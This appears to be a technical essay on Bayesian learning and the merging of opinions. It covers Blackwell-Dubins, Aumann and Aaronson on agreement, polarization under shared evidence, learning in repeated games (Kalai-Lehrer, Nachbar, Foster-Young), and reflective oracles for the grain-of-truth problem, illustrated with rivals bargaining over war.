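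Acemoglu and colleagues' main theorem is that agreement is fragile. However close two agents are to knowing how reliable the signals are, some tiny remaining uncertainty would make each nearly certain that their beliefs will stay substantially apart. But the theorem establishes only that such an uncertainty exists, and whether disagreement lasts depends on its shape. Suppose A expects a share near 0.6 if its army is stronger and 0.4 if it is weaker, while B expects 0.8 and 0.2. The observed share is 0.6, which is 0.2 away from what B expects if A is stronger and 0.4 away from what B expects if A is weaker. If B's density falls with the square of the distance, the evidence favours A being stronger by only 4 to 1, however narrow the density is. If B's density is a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, the evidence favours A being stronger by more than 20 billion to 1. Disagreement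 therefore persists only when the density has fat tails. Even then, B ends up with a probability of 0.8 that A is stronger and A with a probability near 1, which is close enough for a settlement.

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that more reports in A's favour can reasonably make someone less confident in A. In their example of nuclear inspections, radioactive residue at three sites is strong evidence of a secret weapons programme, but residue in every building in the country suggests that the instruments are faulty. They also prove that agreement can be fragile even when beliefs always rise with the share of favourable signals, although the agents are then no longer nearly certain to disagree.

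### Why this does not contradict Blackwell and Dubins

In the example, each side's density for the long-run share is positive everywhere, so the two sides' measures over sequences of reports are mutually absolutely continuous, and d_n goes to 0. In the limit, both sides expect 70 per cent of future reports to favour A, but they still disagree about which army is stronger.

That is possible because even an infinite sequence of reports doesn't reveal which army is stronger. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, explains that the state and the signals' reliability are not jointly *identified*. If A is stronger and the reports are right 70 per cent of the time, they produce the same data as if A is weaker and they are wrong 70 per cent of the time. Doob's theorem doesn't apply, because it requires different parameters to produce different data.

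The Blackwell–Dubins theorem guarantees agreement about future observations, but agents observe the result of a war only if they fight it. Until then, they may have only indirect evidence about who would win, and they can agree in their predictions of all future evidence of this kind while still disagreeing about the winner.

### Evidence that is itself uncertain

Ordinary conditioning requires an agent to become certain of something, such as "today's report favours A". A blurred photograph may give it no such certainty. Suppose the photograph raises A's probability that B has moved its reserves from 0.5 to 0.8. A thinks it would win with probability 0.3 if B has moved them and 0.7 if not. *Jeffrey conditioning*, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed for such cases, keeps those two conditional probabilities and averages them with the new weights:

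0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38.

If the photograph had made A certain, the rule would reduce to ordinary conditioning.

Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, found that opinions still merge when the evidence is uncertain but "solid", though in general not when it is "fluid". Solid evidence fixes an agent's new probability, so a photograph might bring everyone who sees it to a probability of 0.8. Fluid evidence fixes only how far an agent moves. For example, the photograph might multiply everyone's odds by 4, which takes one agent from 0.5 to 0.8 and another from 0.1 to 0.31.

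Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, set out Huttegger's conditions for the solid case. As well as absolute continuity, they include three requirements:

- After each observation, both agents give the same new probabilities to the possibilities that the observation concerns.
- Each agent expects its future probabilities for those possibilities to equal its present ones on average.
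- Events that were extremely improbable at the start never become probable.

The first of these is demanding because it assumes that the agents already agree about what they have just seen. Stewart and Nielsen also extend the result to an agent, or a community, whose opinion is a set of priors. If the set consists of all mixtures of finitely many priors, and every pair of them meets the conditions, the entire set merges at once.

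Fluid evidence can prevent merging. Suppose the photographs keep getting poorer in quality, so that all of them together multiply the odds by only 16. The agent who started at 0.5 ends up near 0.94 and the one who started at 0.1 ends up near 0.64, however many photographs they share.

### Separate evidence about the same question

Agents can come to agree without seeing the same data, as long as each agent's evidence is enough to identify the quantity in question. For example, A and B might watch different coins, each with a bias that determines the same unknown quantity. If both have consistent priors, both learn the quantity and so come to agree about it. But if A learns only the exact strength of A's army and B learns only the exact strength of B's army, neither can tell which army is stronger, even though their combined evidence would settle it. More data of the same kind won't help.

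Both agents can learn the truth without either knowing that the other has. An event is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Approximate common knowledge replaces knowledge at every level with a probability of at least, say, 0.99. Cripps, Ely and colleagues (2008), in *Common Learning*, proved that two agents who each learn a parameter from private signals also acquire approximate common knowledge of it if the signals are independent over time and each agent has only finitely many possible signals.

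The proof shows that doubts about the other agent shrink at each level. Suppose that, if the parameter has its true value, each agent has a 60 per cent chance of seeing a 1 in each period, and the correlation between their signals is 0.5. If A has seen 1s in 64 per cent of periods, it expects B to have seen them in about 62 per cent, and it expects B to think that A has seen them in about 61 per cent. An agent whose data fit the true value therefore expects the other's data to fit it even better than its own.

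With infinitely many possible signals, this argument can fail. In an example that Liang adapts, the signals are whole numbers. Whatever number the first agent sees, it assigns at least some fixed positive probability to the second having seen a number at least as high. Whatever number the second sees, it assigns at least some fixed positive probability to the first having seen the next number up. Their doubts about what the other believes can then extend to ever higher numbers, so one of the two parameter values can never become approximate common knowledge, although both agents learn it. *Common Learning with Intertemporal Dependence* shows that very simple dependence between signals at different times can also prevent common learning. This is a concern for rivals, whose observations of each other are rarely independent.

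A split that both sides prefer to war can exist without common knowledge, but a settlement that requires them to act together may need it. Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 game can be read as a choice about disarming, which benefits a player only if both disarm and conditions are safe. Conditions are probably unsafe, and only player A observes them. If they are safe, A's computer sends a message to B's, and the two computers exchange automatic confirmations until one message is lost. If B receives nothing, it stays armed because conditions are probably unsafe. If A receives no reply, it also stays armed, because its own message is more likely to have been lost than B's reply. The same reasoning applies after any number of confirmations. If A stays armed when conditions are unsafe, the only equilibrium is for both players to always stay armed, even when each knows that disarmament is safe.

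### Exchanging opinions

Agents with private evidence can also tell each other their estimates. Aumann's theorem concerns two agents who start with the same prior and then receive different information. If it is common knowledge that one now gives an event probability q₁ and the other gives it q₂, then q₁ = q₂.

The proof uses the smallest event C that is common knowledge between the two agents. C divides into separate possibilities for what the first agent may have learned, and in each the agent gives the event in question probability q₁. The common prior's probability for that event given C is an average of these values, so it is also q₁. The same argument for the second agent shows that it equals q₂, so q₁ = q₂.

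Agents can reach this point by talking, as an example from Liang shows. Suppose there are nine equally likely states, and A will win the war only in states 3 and 4. A knows only whether the state is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and B knows only whether it is in 1–4, 5–8 or 9. The true state is 1. A announces a probability of 1/3 that it will win, and B announces 1/2. Neither learns anything, and both repeat their estimates. But if A had known that the state was in 4–6, B's first announcement would have revealed that it was 4, and A would now have announced 1. Because A repeated 1/3 instead, B infers that the state is in 1–3 and moves to 1/3 as well.

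Two agents who tell each other only their probabilities need not end up with the opinion they would have held after sharing all their evidence. Suppose there are four equally likely states, and A and B are each estimating the probability that the state is either 1 or 4. A knows whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and B knows whether it is in {1, 3} or {2, 4}. Both say 1/2, so they agree immediately, although their combined evidence would identify the state.

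Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* that such a conversation need not take long. However much private information two agents have, if they share a common prior, their estimates come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ after on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, which can be as short as 2 bits each.

When the agents state their exact estimates, the common prior makes A's estimate equal the average of the estimates that B might hold after hearing it. The expected square of the latest estimate therefore rises with each message by the expected squared gap between speaker and listener. If the gap is still above ε with probability δ, the rise is at least δε². Since a squared probability can't exceed 1, this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times. With ε = 0.4, the gap that decides between war and settlement, and δ = 0.05, the limit is 125 messages.

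The same property makes these conversations quite unlike human ones. In Aaronson's example, Bob thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, while Alice puts the chance at 90 per cent. When she tells him her estimate, she should expect his new estimate to be 90 per cent on average.

Aaronson also gives a procedure that lets agents with limited computing power imitate such a conversation convincingly. Its running time doesn't depend on how much they know, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is about 2 million for the numbers above. He acknowledges that this is impractical but expects that others can improve it.

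He concludes that the main obstacle to agreement is differing priors, not the length of the conversation. He also discusses an argument that these differences are only apparent, because whatever made two people's priors differ must have happened at some time, and before then they had the same prior. The argument would support Harsanyi's principle, but it assumes that an agent must regard its prior as the result of conditioning an earlier one, which the axioms of probability don't require.

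### Agreement between humans and AI systems

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) drops the assumption of a common prior and asks how many messages people and AI systems would need to exchange to agree about a set of objectives. For one person, one AI system and one task, his upper bound is of order D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of possible states of the task. If a state consists of the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, D is about 10³⁰. Aaronson's bound has no D term. Nayebi also finds that agreement takes exponentially longer still when agents have limited computing power and noisy messages.

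Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, adds lower bounds on communication. With N agents and M tasks, some cases require on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, however the agents communicate. He infers that people can't efficiently encode all human values in AI systems and should instead agree on a short list of values.

The upper bound seems to need a further assumption. Nayebi's proof relies on the claim that, as long as two agents disagree, their messages will keep giving at least one of them new information. This can fail without a common prior. In the first section, A and B gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the coin favouring heads before seeing any tosses. If they know each other's priors and have no private information, each already knows what the other will say, so they learn nothing from talking and the gap of 0.4 remains. Conversation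 helps when agents have different information, but agents who differ only in their priors need new evidence.

### Reasons to withhold or distort evidence

Aumann and Aaronson also assume that the agents are honest. Nayebi remarks that strategic misreporting can only make agreement harder, and Fearon pointed out that rivals who are bargaining have reasons to misreport. Suppose only A knows whether its army is strong. If B offered better terms whenever A claimed to be strong, A would make that claim even when it was weak, so B would learn nothing from the claim.

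B would learn more from evidence that A can't fake. If B knew that A could prove its strength without giving anything up, A's silence would suggest weakness. But a strong A might also stay silent to keep a weapon secret.

Rivals with different priors have one reason to seek evidence together. Liang presents a theorem by Kartik, Lee and Suen that, under certain conditions, each agent expects more informative evidence to bring the other's opinion closer to its own. With the coin from the first section, A expects one toss to move B's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 on average, while B expects it to move A's from 0.9 to about 0.86, so both might welcome a public toss.

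That reason no longer holds once A has seen some tosses in private, because A can show B only the ones that help its case. B will see three quarters heads if the coin favours heads and A reports the tosses honestly, or if the coin favours tails and A hides eight of every nine tails. Unless B knows how A chooses what to show, it faces the same problem as with the daily reports, and more tosses won't solve it.

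## How much evidence convergence takes

Even if A and B hide nothing and meet the first four premises, they may have to act before their opinions have merged. Premise 5 rules this out by assuming that enough evidence arrives in time. The amount needed depends on their priors and on the question they disagree about, and more evidence can temporarily make the disagreement worse.

### When shared evidence drives agents apart

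In the election example from the first section, two polling experts moved further apart after learning the same primary results. Nielsen and Stewart give an exact condition for this kind of polarization. Let W be the disputed event, and suppose that the P-agent gives it a probability no higher than the Q-agent does, with neither at 0 or 1. Evidence E lowers the first probability and raises the second if and only if

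P(E | W)/P(E | not W) < 1 < Q(E | W)/Q(E | not W).

Each of these likelihood ratios is the probability of the evidence if W occurs divided by its probability if W doesn't. The first expert's ratio is 7/10, so its odds that the first party will win fall from 5/7 to 1/2. The second expert's ratio is 10/7, so its odds rise from 7/5 to 2. The condition applies to any amount of evidence, because a run of a million observations is also a single event E.

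Agents who agree about likelihoods therefore never move in opposite directions, but the gap between them can still grow. If one agent's odds are R times the other's, shared evidence leaves R unchanged, and the gap between their probabilities can reach at most (√R − 1)/(√R + 1). In the first section A's odds were 9 and B's were 1, so R was 9 and the gap could rise from 0.4 to at most 0.5, which it reached after one tail. If R is below about 5.4, the gap never reaches 0.4, so agents who agree about likelihoods can always settle a war that depends on W.

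Agents who start with the same probability for an event can diverge if they disagree about likelihoods. In the first section, a fair coin toss moved two agents from 0.5 each to 0.1 and 0.9. The event could be A's victory in a war with B, with A as the agent who moves to 0.9 after heads. Each side then expects to win and values a fight over 100 dollars at 70 dollars. After tails the estimates are reversed, so each side expects to lose, and they settle easily.

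Both sides can foresee this, which also prevents an early settlement. If they would split the money evenly after tails, each expects to get 60 dollars on average by waiting for the toss, and no split of 100 dollars gives both that much now.

Polarization about one event need not increase disagreement overall. In the election example, the total variation distance between the experts is 1/3 both before and after the primaries. Nielsen and Stewart then change the first expert's prior so that the distance rises from 7/24 to 1/3. They show that neither kind of polarization, about one event or overall, implies the other.

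They also cite a 1979 experiment by Lord and colleagues, in which people read the same conflicting studies on whether the death penalty deters crime and came away disagreeing more strongly. Two psychologists later claimed that no imaginable standard of good reasoning would justify this behaviour. The likelihood-ratio condition refutes that claim, though it doesn't show that the people in the experiment reasoned well.

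### Any finite history is possible

Mailath and Samuelson (2019), in *Learning under Diverse World Views*, prove that Bayesian updating from different priors places no restriction on finite sequences of beliefs, however long, except that good news must be possible whenever bad news is. Their agents see the same information and know exactly which states of the world make an event true, so they differ only in their priors. If an agent's beliefs after each possible run of observations meet this condition, some prior produces exactly those beliefs.

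The proof builds the prior one observation at a time. Suppose we want an agent's confidence in victory to go from 0.5 to 0.6 after a head and to 0.45 after a tail. This works if the agent gives a head probability 1/3, because 1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.45 = 0.5. In the same way, we can find priors under which A and B both grow more confident of victory throughout the first million tosses they actually observe. If the tosses would eventually settle who wins, each agent is still certain that its own belief will converge to the truth, but no fixed number of tosses is enough to bring the agents close to agreement for every pair of priors.

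Mailath and Samuelson contrast these agents with others who differ only in which variables they consider relevant, and whose beliefs about those variables are tied to the data. If such agents share all their information and consider all of it relevant, they agree at every stage. They don't need a long run of evidence, but only because the model already restricts their beliefs far more than the merging theorems do.

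### How fast the sceptic and the optimist agree

We can calculate the speed of merging for particular priors. After n tosses, the centres of the sceptic's and the optimist's posteriors for a coin's bias are 7/(n + 9) apart. If the coin lands heads 65 per cent of the time, each posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.48/√n. The total variation distance between two normal curves with the same standard deviation is about 0.4 times the gap between their centres divided by that standard deviation, as long as the gap is small. So d_n is about 5.85/√n, and halving the disagreement takes four times as many tosses. QuantEcon computes the exact averages, which are close to this.

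| Tosses seen | Average d_n for a coin with bias 0.65 | Gap between forecasts of the next toss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.519 | 0.064 |
| 500 | 0.255 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 0.183 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.058 | 0.0007 |

If a war depends on the next coin toss, nine shared tosses bring the two agents' beliefs close enough for them to settle, whatever the tosses show. If the war could depend on any fact about the coin's future tosses, they need roughly 200.

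Convergence takes longer with other coins. QuantEcon also simulates 80 sequences of tosses, each with a bias drawn at random from the sceptic's prior, as the Blackwell–Dubins theorem assumes. The average d_n is 0.489 after 500 tosses and 0.299 after 2,000, and about a third of the sequences still have a d_n of 0.30 or more at the end. The five slowest sequences all have biases below 0.004, which the optimist initially considered extremely improbable.

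Suppose the sceptic and the optimist have both seen a coin land heads twice in 2,000 tosses. Their probabilities of heads on the next toss are almost the same (0.0015 and 0.005), but d_n is still about 0.86. The sceptic gives a probability of 0.42 that at least one of the next 400 tosses will land heads, and the optimist gives 0.84, a gap large enough to rule out a settlement.

Agreement about the probability of a rare event depends on how many times the event has happened. After k heads, the optimist's probability of a head on the next toss is (8 + k)/(1 + k) times the sceptic's. Until a head occurs, it stays eight times as high, however many tails they see.

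Catalano and Lavenant (2023), in *Merging Rate of Opinions via Optimal Transport on Random Measures*, study agents with Dirichlet priors and assume nothing about where the data come from. They measure disagreement by how far probability must be moved to turn one agent's opinion into the other's. By this measure, after n observations, the agents approach each other at a rate of 1/n, while neither can approach the truth faster than 1/√n. Agents can therefore agree closely long before their beliefs are accurate, so close agreement is poor evidence of accuracy.

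Catalano and Lavenant also find that the first observations can increase disagreement between agents who start with the same best guess but hold it with different confidence. Suppose two agents both expect heads with probability 0.5, but one's Dirichlet prior has a total weight of 100 and the other's has a total weight of 1. After ten heads in a row, the first gives heads a probability of 0.55 and the second gives it 0.95.

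### A limit on total error

An agent that gives the truth some positive weight can make only a limited amount of error over its whole life. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* contains a short proof. Let Q be the true process, and let P be the agent's mixture of hypotheses, in which Q has weight w. The mixture gives every run of data at least w times its true probability, so

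ln [Q(x₁…x_n)/P(x₁…x_n)] ≤ ln(1/w).

The probability of a run is a product of one-step forecasts, so the left side is a sum with one term for each observation. The average of each term under Q is the expected KL divergence of the agent's forecast from the true one. Adding these up gives

total expected error ≤ ln(1/w) nats,

for any n. An agent that gives the truth a weight of only 2^(−100) has a limit of 69.3 nats. If the true sequence is deterministic, the probabilities that such an agent gives to wrong next symbols also add up to at most 69.3, by an argument in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*.

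This also limits how often two agents can disagree by a given amount. A forecast whose total variation distance from the truth is g has a KL divergence from it of at least 2g² nats. If two agents' forecasts are 0.4 apart in a round, their KL divergences therefore sum to at least 0.16 nats. Two agents that each give the truth a weight of 2^(−100) can be that far apart in at most about 870 rounds on average, however long they keep forecasting.

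Many agents, including the sceptic and the optimist, give the exact truth a weight of 0. *Entropy bounds on Bayesian learning* (Gossner and Tomala, 2008) bounds the average error over n observations in such cases, in terms of the KL divergence for the whole run. For the sceptic and the optimist, this divergence grows without limit, but only about as fast as half of ln n, so their average error still goes to 0.

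None of these bounds determines when the errors occur. Suppose a coin is always fair, but an agent gives this a probability of 2^(−100). It gives the rest to the hypothesis that the coin is fair for a million tosses and then starts to land heads 95 per cent of the time. The agent's first million forecasts are perfect. It then gives heads a probability of 0.95 for about 80 tosses, until it has seen enough evidence to conclude that the coin is still fair. If it must decide whether to fight during those 80 tosses, it will rely on bad forecasts despite its accurate record.

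### First wars and changing conditions

A bound of 870 bad rounds reassures agents who bet on thousands of similar events, but a war may happen only once. Two rivals who have never fought must rely on indirect evidence, such as exercises, weapons tests and other people's wars, and decide how closely each resembles the war they might fight.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) illustrates the difficulty with a horse race. Counting all of a horse's past races equally makes no sense, because the track, the rivals and the weather differ. But if we count only races that match today's in every respect, we have none to count. Statisticians call this the *reference class* problem.

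Suppose that the larger army won 75 of the last 100 wars, but the smaller army won eight of the ten in which it had a new weapon. A has the larger army and B has a new weapon. Both know the whole record, but A puts its chance of winning at 0.75 and B puts its own at 0.8. These add up to 1.55, which is far too high for a settlement. Another hundred ordinary wars would make A's figure more precise without showing whether it is the right one to use. A Bayesian would give each reference class some weight, but those weights come from the prior until wars like this one have occurred.

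Changing conditions cause a similar shortage of evidence. Nine tosses of one coin are enough for the sceptic and the optimist to settle a dispute about the next toss. But if someone replaces the coin after every nine tosses, and each agent returns to its original prior for each new coin, their forecasts stay at least 0.41 apart even after thousands of tosses.

These two agents violate premise 3 because each is certain of a different average bias across all the coins. If they were unsure how the coins were made, they could learn about this from the old coins, and their initial beliefs about each new coin would be closer. So past evidence can remain useful in a changing world, but only if the changes follow a pattern the agents can learn.

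### What greater capability buys

More capable agents can gather more data, which helps if more relevant data exists, and they can learn more from each observation. Suppose two armies hold exercises, and the margin of victory is normally distributed with a mean of half a standard deviation in favour of the stronger army. An agent that records only the winner gets about 0.31 nats of evidence per exercise, on average, about which army is stronger, while an agent that measures the margin gets 0.5. The agent that measures the margin learns as much from 10 exercises as the other does from 16.

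An agent can consider many more hypotheses without greatly raising the limit on its total error. If it spreads its prior evenly over a thousand times as many hypotheses, the limit rises by only ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, and the larger set is much more likely to include the truth.

But even capable agents can't observe the results of wars that haven't happened, and their capability doesn't determine how two of them should weigh the evidence they have instead. Learning faster may not give them more time to converge either, since they may also have to decide faster.

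Agents that are very accurate on average can be badly wrong in rare situations. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) compares an ideal Bayesian mixture with a learned predictor that falls short of it by at most η bits, on average over data drawn from the mixture. In an environment with weight w in the mixture, the ideal predictor's total squared error is at most of order log(1/w). The learned predictor's error can be larger by up to order η/w, and the paper proves that this bound is tight. Averaged over environments by weight, the extra error is only of order η.

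Their proof puts the errors where they barely affect the average score. Suppose the mixture gives some opening run of data a probability of one in a million. A predictor can replace its next 10,000 forecasts after that run with even odds and lose at most 0.01 bits on average. In a deterministic world that begins with that run, those 10,000 forecasts will be no better than coin tosses. Another predictor without these errors could be nearly certain of each outcome. Their probabilities would then differ by about 0.5, which would rule out a settlement even though their average scores are almost identical.

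Li and Teng propose training on more examples of important but rare tasks. They prove that if no environment is more than C times as common in use as it was in training, the average error is at most of order log C + Cη. For a first war, the extra examples would have to come from simulations, and two rivals that disagree about who would win could build that disagreement into their simulators.

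## Predicting agents who are themselves learning

In a conflict, A mostly has to predict B's behaviour. Unlike a coin toss, that behaviour depends partly on B's predictions about A, and both agents revise their predictions as they go. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that Bayesian players can still learn to forecast each other if their beliefs are compatible with the strategies they actually use.

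### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

In an *infinitely repeated game*, the same players face the same choices every round, and each sees what the others did. A *strategy* gives the probability of each action a player might take next, for every possible history of play. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. In an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, no player could gain more than ε that way. Each player knows its own payoffs, has a prior over the others' strategies, and chooses a best response to that prior.

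Let Q be the probability measure that the players' actual strategies generate over infinite sequences of play. Let P_A be A's forecast of play, which combines A's own strategy with its beliefs about B's, and let P_B be B's forecast. The theorem assumes that Q ≪ P_A and Q ≪ P_B, meaning that any event with positive probability under Q also has positive probability under both forecasts. Then, for every ε > 0, with Q-probability 1 there is a round after which both players' forecasts of all future play are within ε of the probabilities under Q, and play is close to what some ε-Nash equilibrium would produce.

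The first half is the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, with actual play as the process that generates the data. Since both players' forecasts merge with Q, they also merge with each other.

The second half is easiest to see when the forecasts have become exactly right. A's strategy is then a best response to a belief about B that is correct for everything that actually happens, but may be wrong about how B would react to moves A never makes. We can construct a strategy for B that matches B's real one along the actual course of play and, if A departs from that course, does whatever A expected. A's strategy is a best response to this constructed strategy. We can construct a strategy for A in the same way, and the two constructed strategies form a Nash equilibrium that produces exactly the play that occurred.

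*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) discusses a simple case, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two rivals each choose every month whether to keep a truce or raid the other. Raiding always gives the raider a better result that month, but both prefer a lasting truce to lasting raids. Each considers only strategies that keep the truce until a set date or until the other side raids, whichever comes first, and then raid forever. The set date may be "never".

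Suppose A gives probability 0.9 to B never raiding first, 0.05 to a first raid in month one, and 0.025 to one in month two, halving each month after that, and B has the same beliefs about A. If both care enough about the future, each side's best response is to keep the truce unless the other breaks it. The other side considered this strategy possible. The truce then lasts, and the distance between A's forecast and actual play falls from 0.1 at the start to about 0.003 after five months without a raid.

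If their priors made the two sides more suspicious of each other, one would raid first and both would then raid forever. This is also an equilibrium, in which each side keeps raiding because it correctly expects the other to raid. So accurate forecasts don't ensure peace in this game. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* similarly notes that its convergence theorem doesn't imply that players will end up cooperating.

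### Why the condition concerns behaviour as well as beliefs

Here the agents' priors help determine the process that generates the data, so we can't fix that process first and then ask whether an agent's prior allows for it, as we could in earlier sections. If we broaden A's prior to cover more of B's possible strategies, A's best response may change, and B's prior may not allow for the new response.

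*Matching pennies* shows how this can go wrong. Each round, A and B both choose heads or tails. A wins 1 if the choices match, and B wins 1 if they differ. A defender who guards one of two passes and an attacker who picks one face the same problem. Suppose each player believes the other's choices are independent tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, with a uniform prior over that bias. A's best response is to choose the side B has chosen more often, and B's is to choose the side A has chosen less often. Both choose heads when indifferent.

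| Rounds | A chooses | B chooses | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads | A |
| 2–3 | heads | tails | B |
| 4–6 | tails | tails | A |
| 7–10 | tails | heads | B |
| 11–15 | heads | heads | A |
| 16–21 | heads | tails | B |

Each winning streak is one round longer than the last. In the hundredth streak, B chooses heads 100 times in a row and wins every time, while A puts the probability of heads between 0.49 and 0.50 throughout. Both players' forecasts approach one half, but anyone who knew the rule behind the moves could predict each one with certainty. Each player's prior included every possible bias but gave probability 0 to what the other player did.

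These errors would not prevent a settlement, because the players are badly wrong about each other without being mutually optimistic. By the hundredth streak, each side puts its chance of winning the next round at no more than about 0.51, so the two estimates add up to barely more than 1.

### Nachbar's obstacle

The example can't easily be repaired by having each player consider more strategies, such as the rule "choose what the other has chosen more often". The best response to a prior that includes this rule is a new strategy, which the other player must then consider as well. In 1997 John Nachbar proved that in many games, adding strategies in this way can't produce a satisfactory set.

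Suppose A's best response to its beliefs is a deterministic strategy α, and A thinks B might use a strategy β that computes α's next choice and makes the opposite one. If B uses β, A loses every round. A never learns to predict β, because if it did, it would match B's next choice and win. A could exclude β from its prior, but β is no more complicated than α, so A would have to assume that B can't do something about as hard as what A does itself.

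Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarize Nachbar's results as a conflict between four conditions on a set of strategies:

- Each player learns to predict the other's actions when both use strategies from the set.
- The set stays the same under simple modifications, such as swapping heads and tails.
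- For every strategy in the set that randomizes, the set also contains a deterministic one that always takes an action to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has an approximate best response in the set.

No set satisfies all four in a game like matching pennies. Nachbar's theorem doesn't cover the truce example, because it excludes games with a dominant action, and raiding is the better choice in any single month whatever the other side does. Even so, the example is fragile, because the set no longer contains its own best responses if the players also consider "tit for tat", which copies the other side's last move.

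β resembles the sequence in Putnam's argument, which always defies a given forecaster. No one had a reason to produce that sequence, but in matching pennies B wins by doing so.

### Foster and Young's obstacle

A could protect itself by randomizing, since β can't reliably choose the opposite of a fair coin toss. But an agent that maximizes its expected payoff is willing to randomize only if it expects exactly the same payoff from both actions. *Impossibility of predicting* (Foster and Young, 2001) showed that in some very simple games with incomplete information, players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, or come close to a Nash equilibrium.

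To see the difficulty in matching pennies, suppose each player gets a small bonus e whenever it wins with heads. Before the first round, each player privately learns its own e, drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Suppose also that the players care only about the current round and that their beliefs about each other don't depend on their own bonuses. A is then indifferent between heads and tails only if it believes B will choose heads with probability exactly 1/(2 + e). There are countably many finite histories, so A's forecasts can take only countably many values, and the probability that any of them equals 1/(2 + e) is 0. The same is true for B, with its own indifference point.

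So with probability 1, neither player ever randomizes. If both learned to predict the other's choices, both would win nearly every round, which is impossible. At least one of them must keep making bad forecasts.

This argument relies on exact optimization. If e is 0.003 and B tosses a fair coin, A loses less than 0.001 per round by also tossing one. Two players who accept such small losses could both toss fair coins and forecast each other correctly. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* studies such players, whose strategies are only approximately best responses to their beliefs. Each holds a hypothesis about the other's strategy, often tests it against recent play, and adopts a new one if the hypothesis fails. They aren't strict Bayesians, so they violate premise 1 of the argument about war, though this may not matter.

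### The grain-of-truth problem

Kalai and Lehrer's condition holds if each player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategy the other player actually uses. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best responses of Bayesian players whose priors give positive probability to every strategy in the set.

The set of all computable strategies, which seems a natural candidate, is too small for two agents A and B that both use universal priors. Such a prior gives weight to every computable strategy, but it is itself uncomputable, and so, in general, is an agent that uses it to choose its actions. Each agent is therefore outside the set that the other considers. As Leike and colleagues put it, a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, and two agents can't each be more powerful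 than the other. Direct simulation doesn't help, because A would have to simulate B simulating A, and so on without end.

Their solution gives every agent access to the same *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may toss coins and consult the oracle themselves. Each question is whether a given program, run on a given input, outputs 1 with probability greater than some number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random. It also has some freedom in its answers about programs that might never produce an output.

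The oracle avoids a paradox because it can randomize. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the oracle returns yes and 1 if it returns no. If the oracle always returned yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always returned no, the program would always output 1, so the oracle would be wrong in both cases. The oracle is consistent only if it returns yes half the time, which makes the program's output a fair coin toss, like the equilibrium choice in matching pennies.

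Now take the set of all strategies that a program can carry out with the oracle's help. It includes every computable strategy. To show that it includes best responses, Leike and colleagues consider an agent that must choose between two actions. The agent can estimate the value of each as precisely as it likes, but no finite calculation can establish that two values are exactly equal. So the agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

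(value of heads − value of tails + 1)/2

and asks the oracle whether this exceeds one half. If A thinks B will choose heads with probability 0.6, the values are 0.6 and 0.4, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.6, and the oracle's answer leads A to choose heads. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and either choice is a best response.

### What the solution proves

In a known, computable repeated game, Bayesian players with suitable priors over this set satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition, so they learn to forecast play and approach an ε-Nash equilibrium. Leike and colleagues stated this result in 2016, and Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, proved it in full in 2025. They also corrected the earlier claim that players must know the others are Bayesian. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing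 heads about half the time.

Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply because the set violates his third condition. The set contains a strategy that, in round t, does the opposite of what the t-th program on a list would most likely do, and no deterministic strategy in the set can always agree with it. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply either, because it requires payoffs that can be any real number. Here there are only countably many programs, and the oracle's answers about programs that never finish can be set so that two actions have exactly equal values.

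The result is weaker when the players don't know the game. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two Bayesians play matching pennies without knowing that they have an opponent. A repeats heads, heads, tails, and B always chooses heads, so A wins two thirds of the rounds. Each could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. But both have dogmatic priors (described in the section on universal priors) that make them nearly certain that departing from their routines would be ruinous. Both correctly predict how often they will win, but they never reach an equilibrium.

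*Thompson sampling* solves this by making the agents explore. Each agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues proved that in any computable game with any number of players, if all the agents use Thompson sampling over the set of hypotheses that the oracle makes possible, the probability that each is playing an ε-best response goes to 1.

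No computer can implement a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues showed that one such oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can keep revising its answer to each question and eventually settle on the right one. Their program builds a table of answers to the first k questions, checks it by running the programs those questions are about for k steps, and backtracks if it finds an inconsistency. One can't tell at any stage whether an answer is final, so an agent that must act by a deadline has to rely on answers that may still change, and the theorem doesn't bound the error in them.

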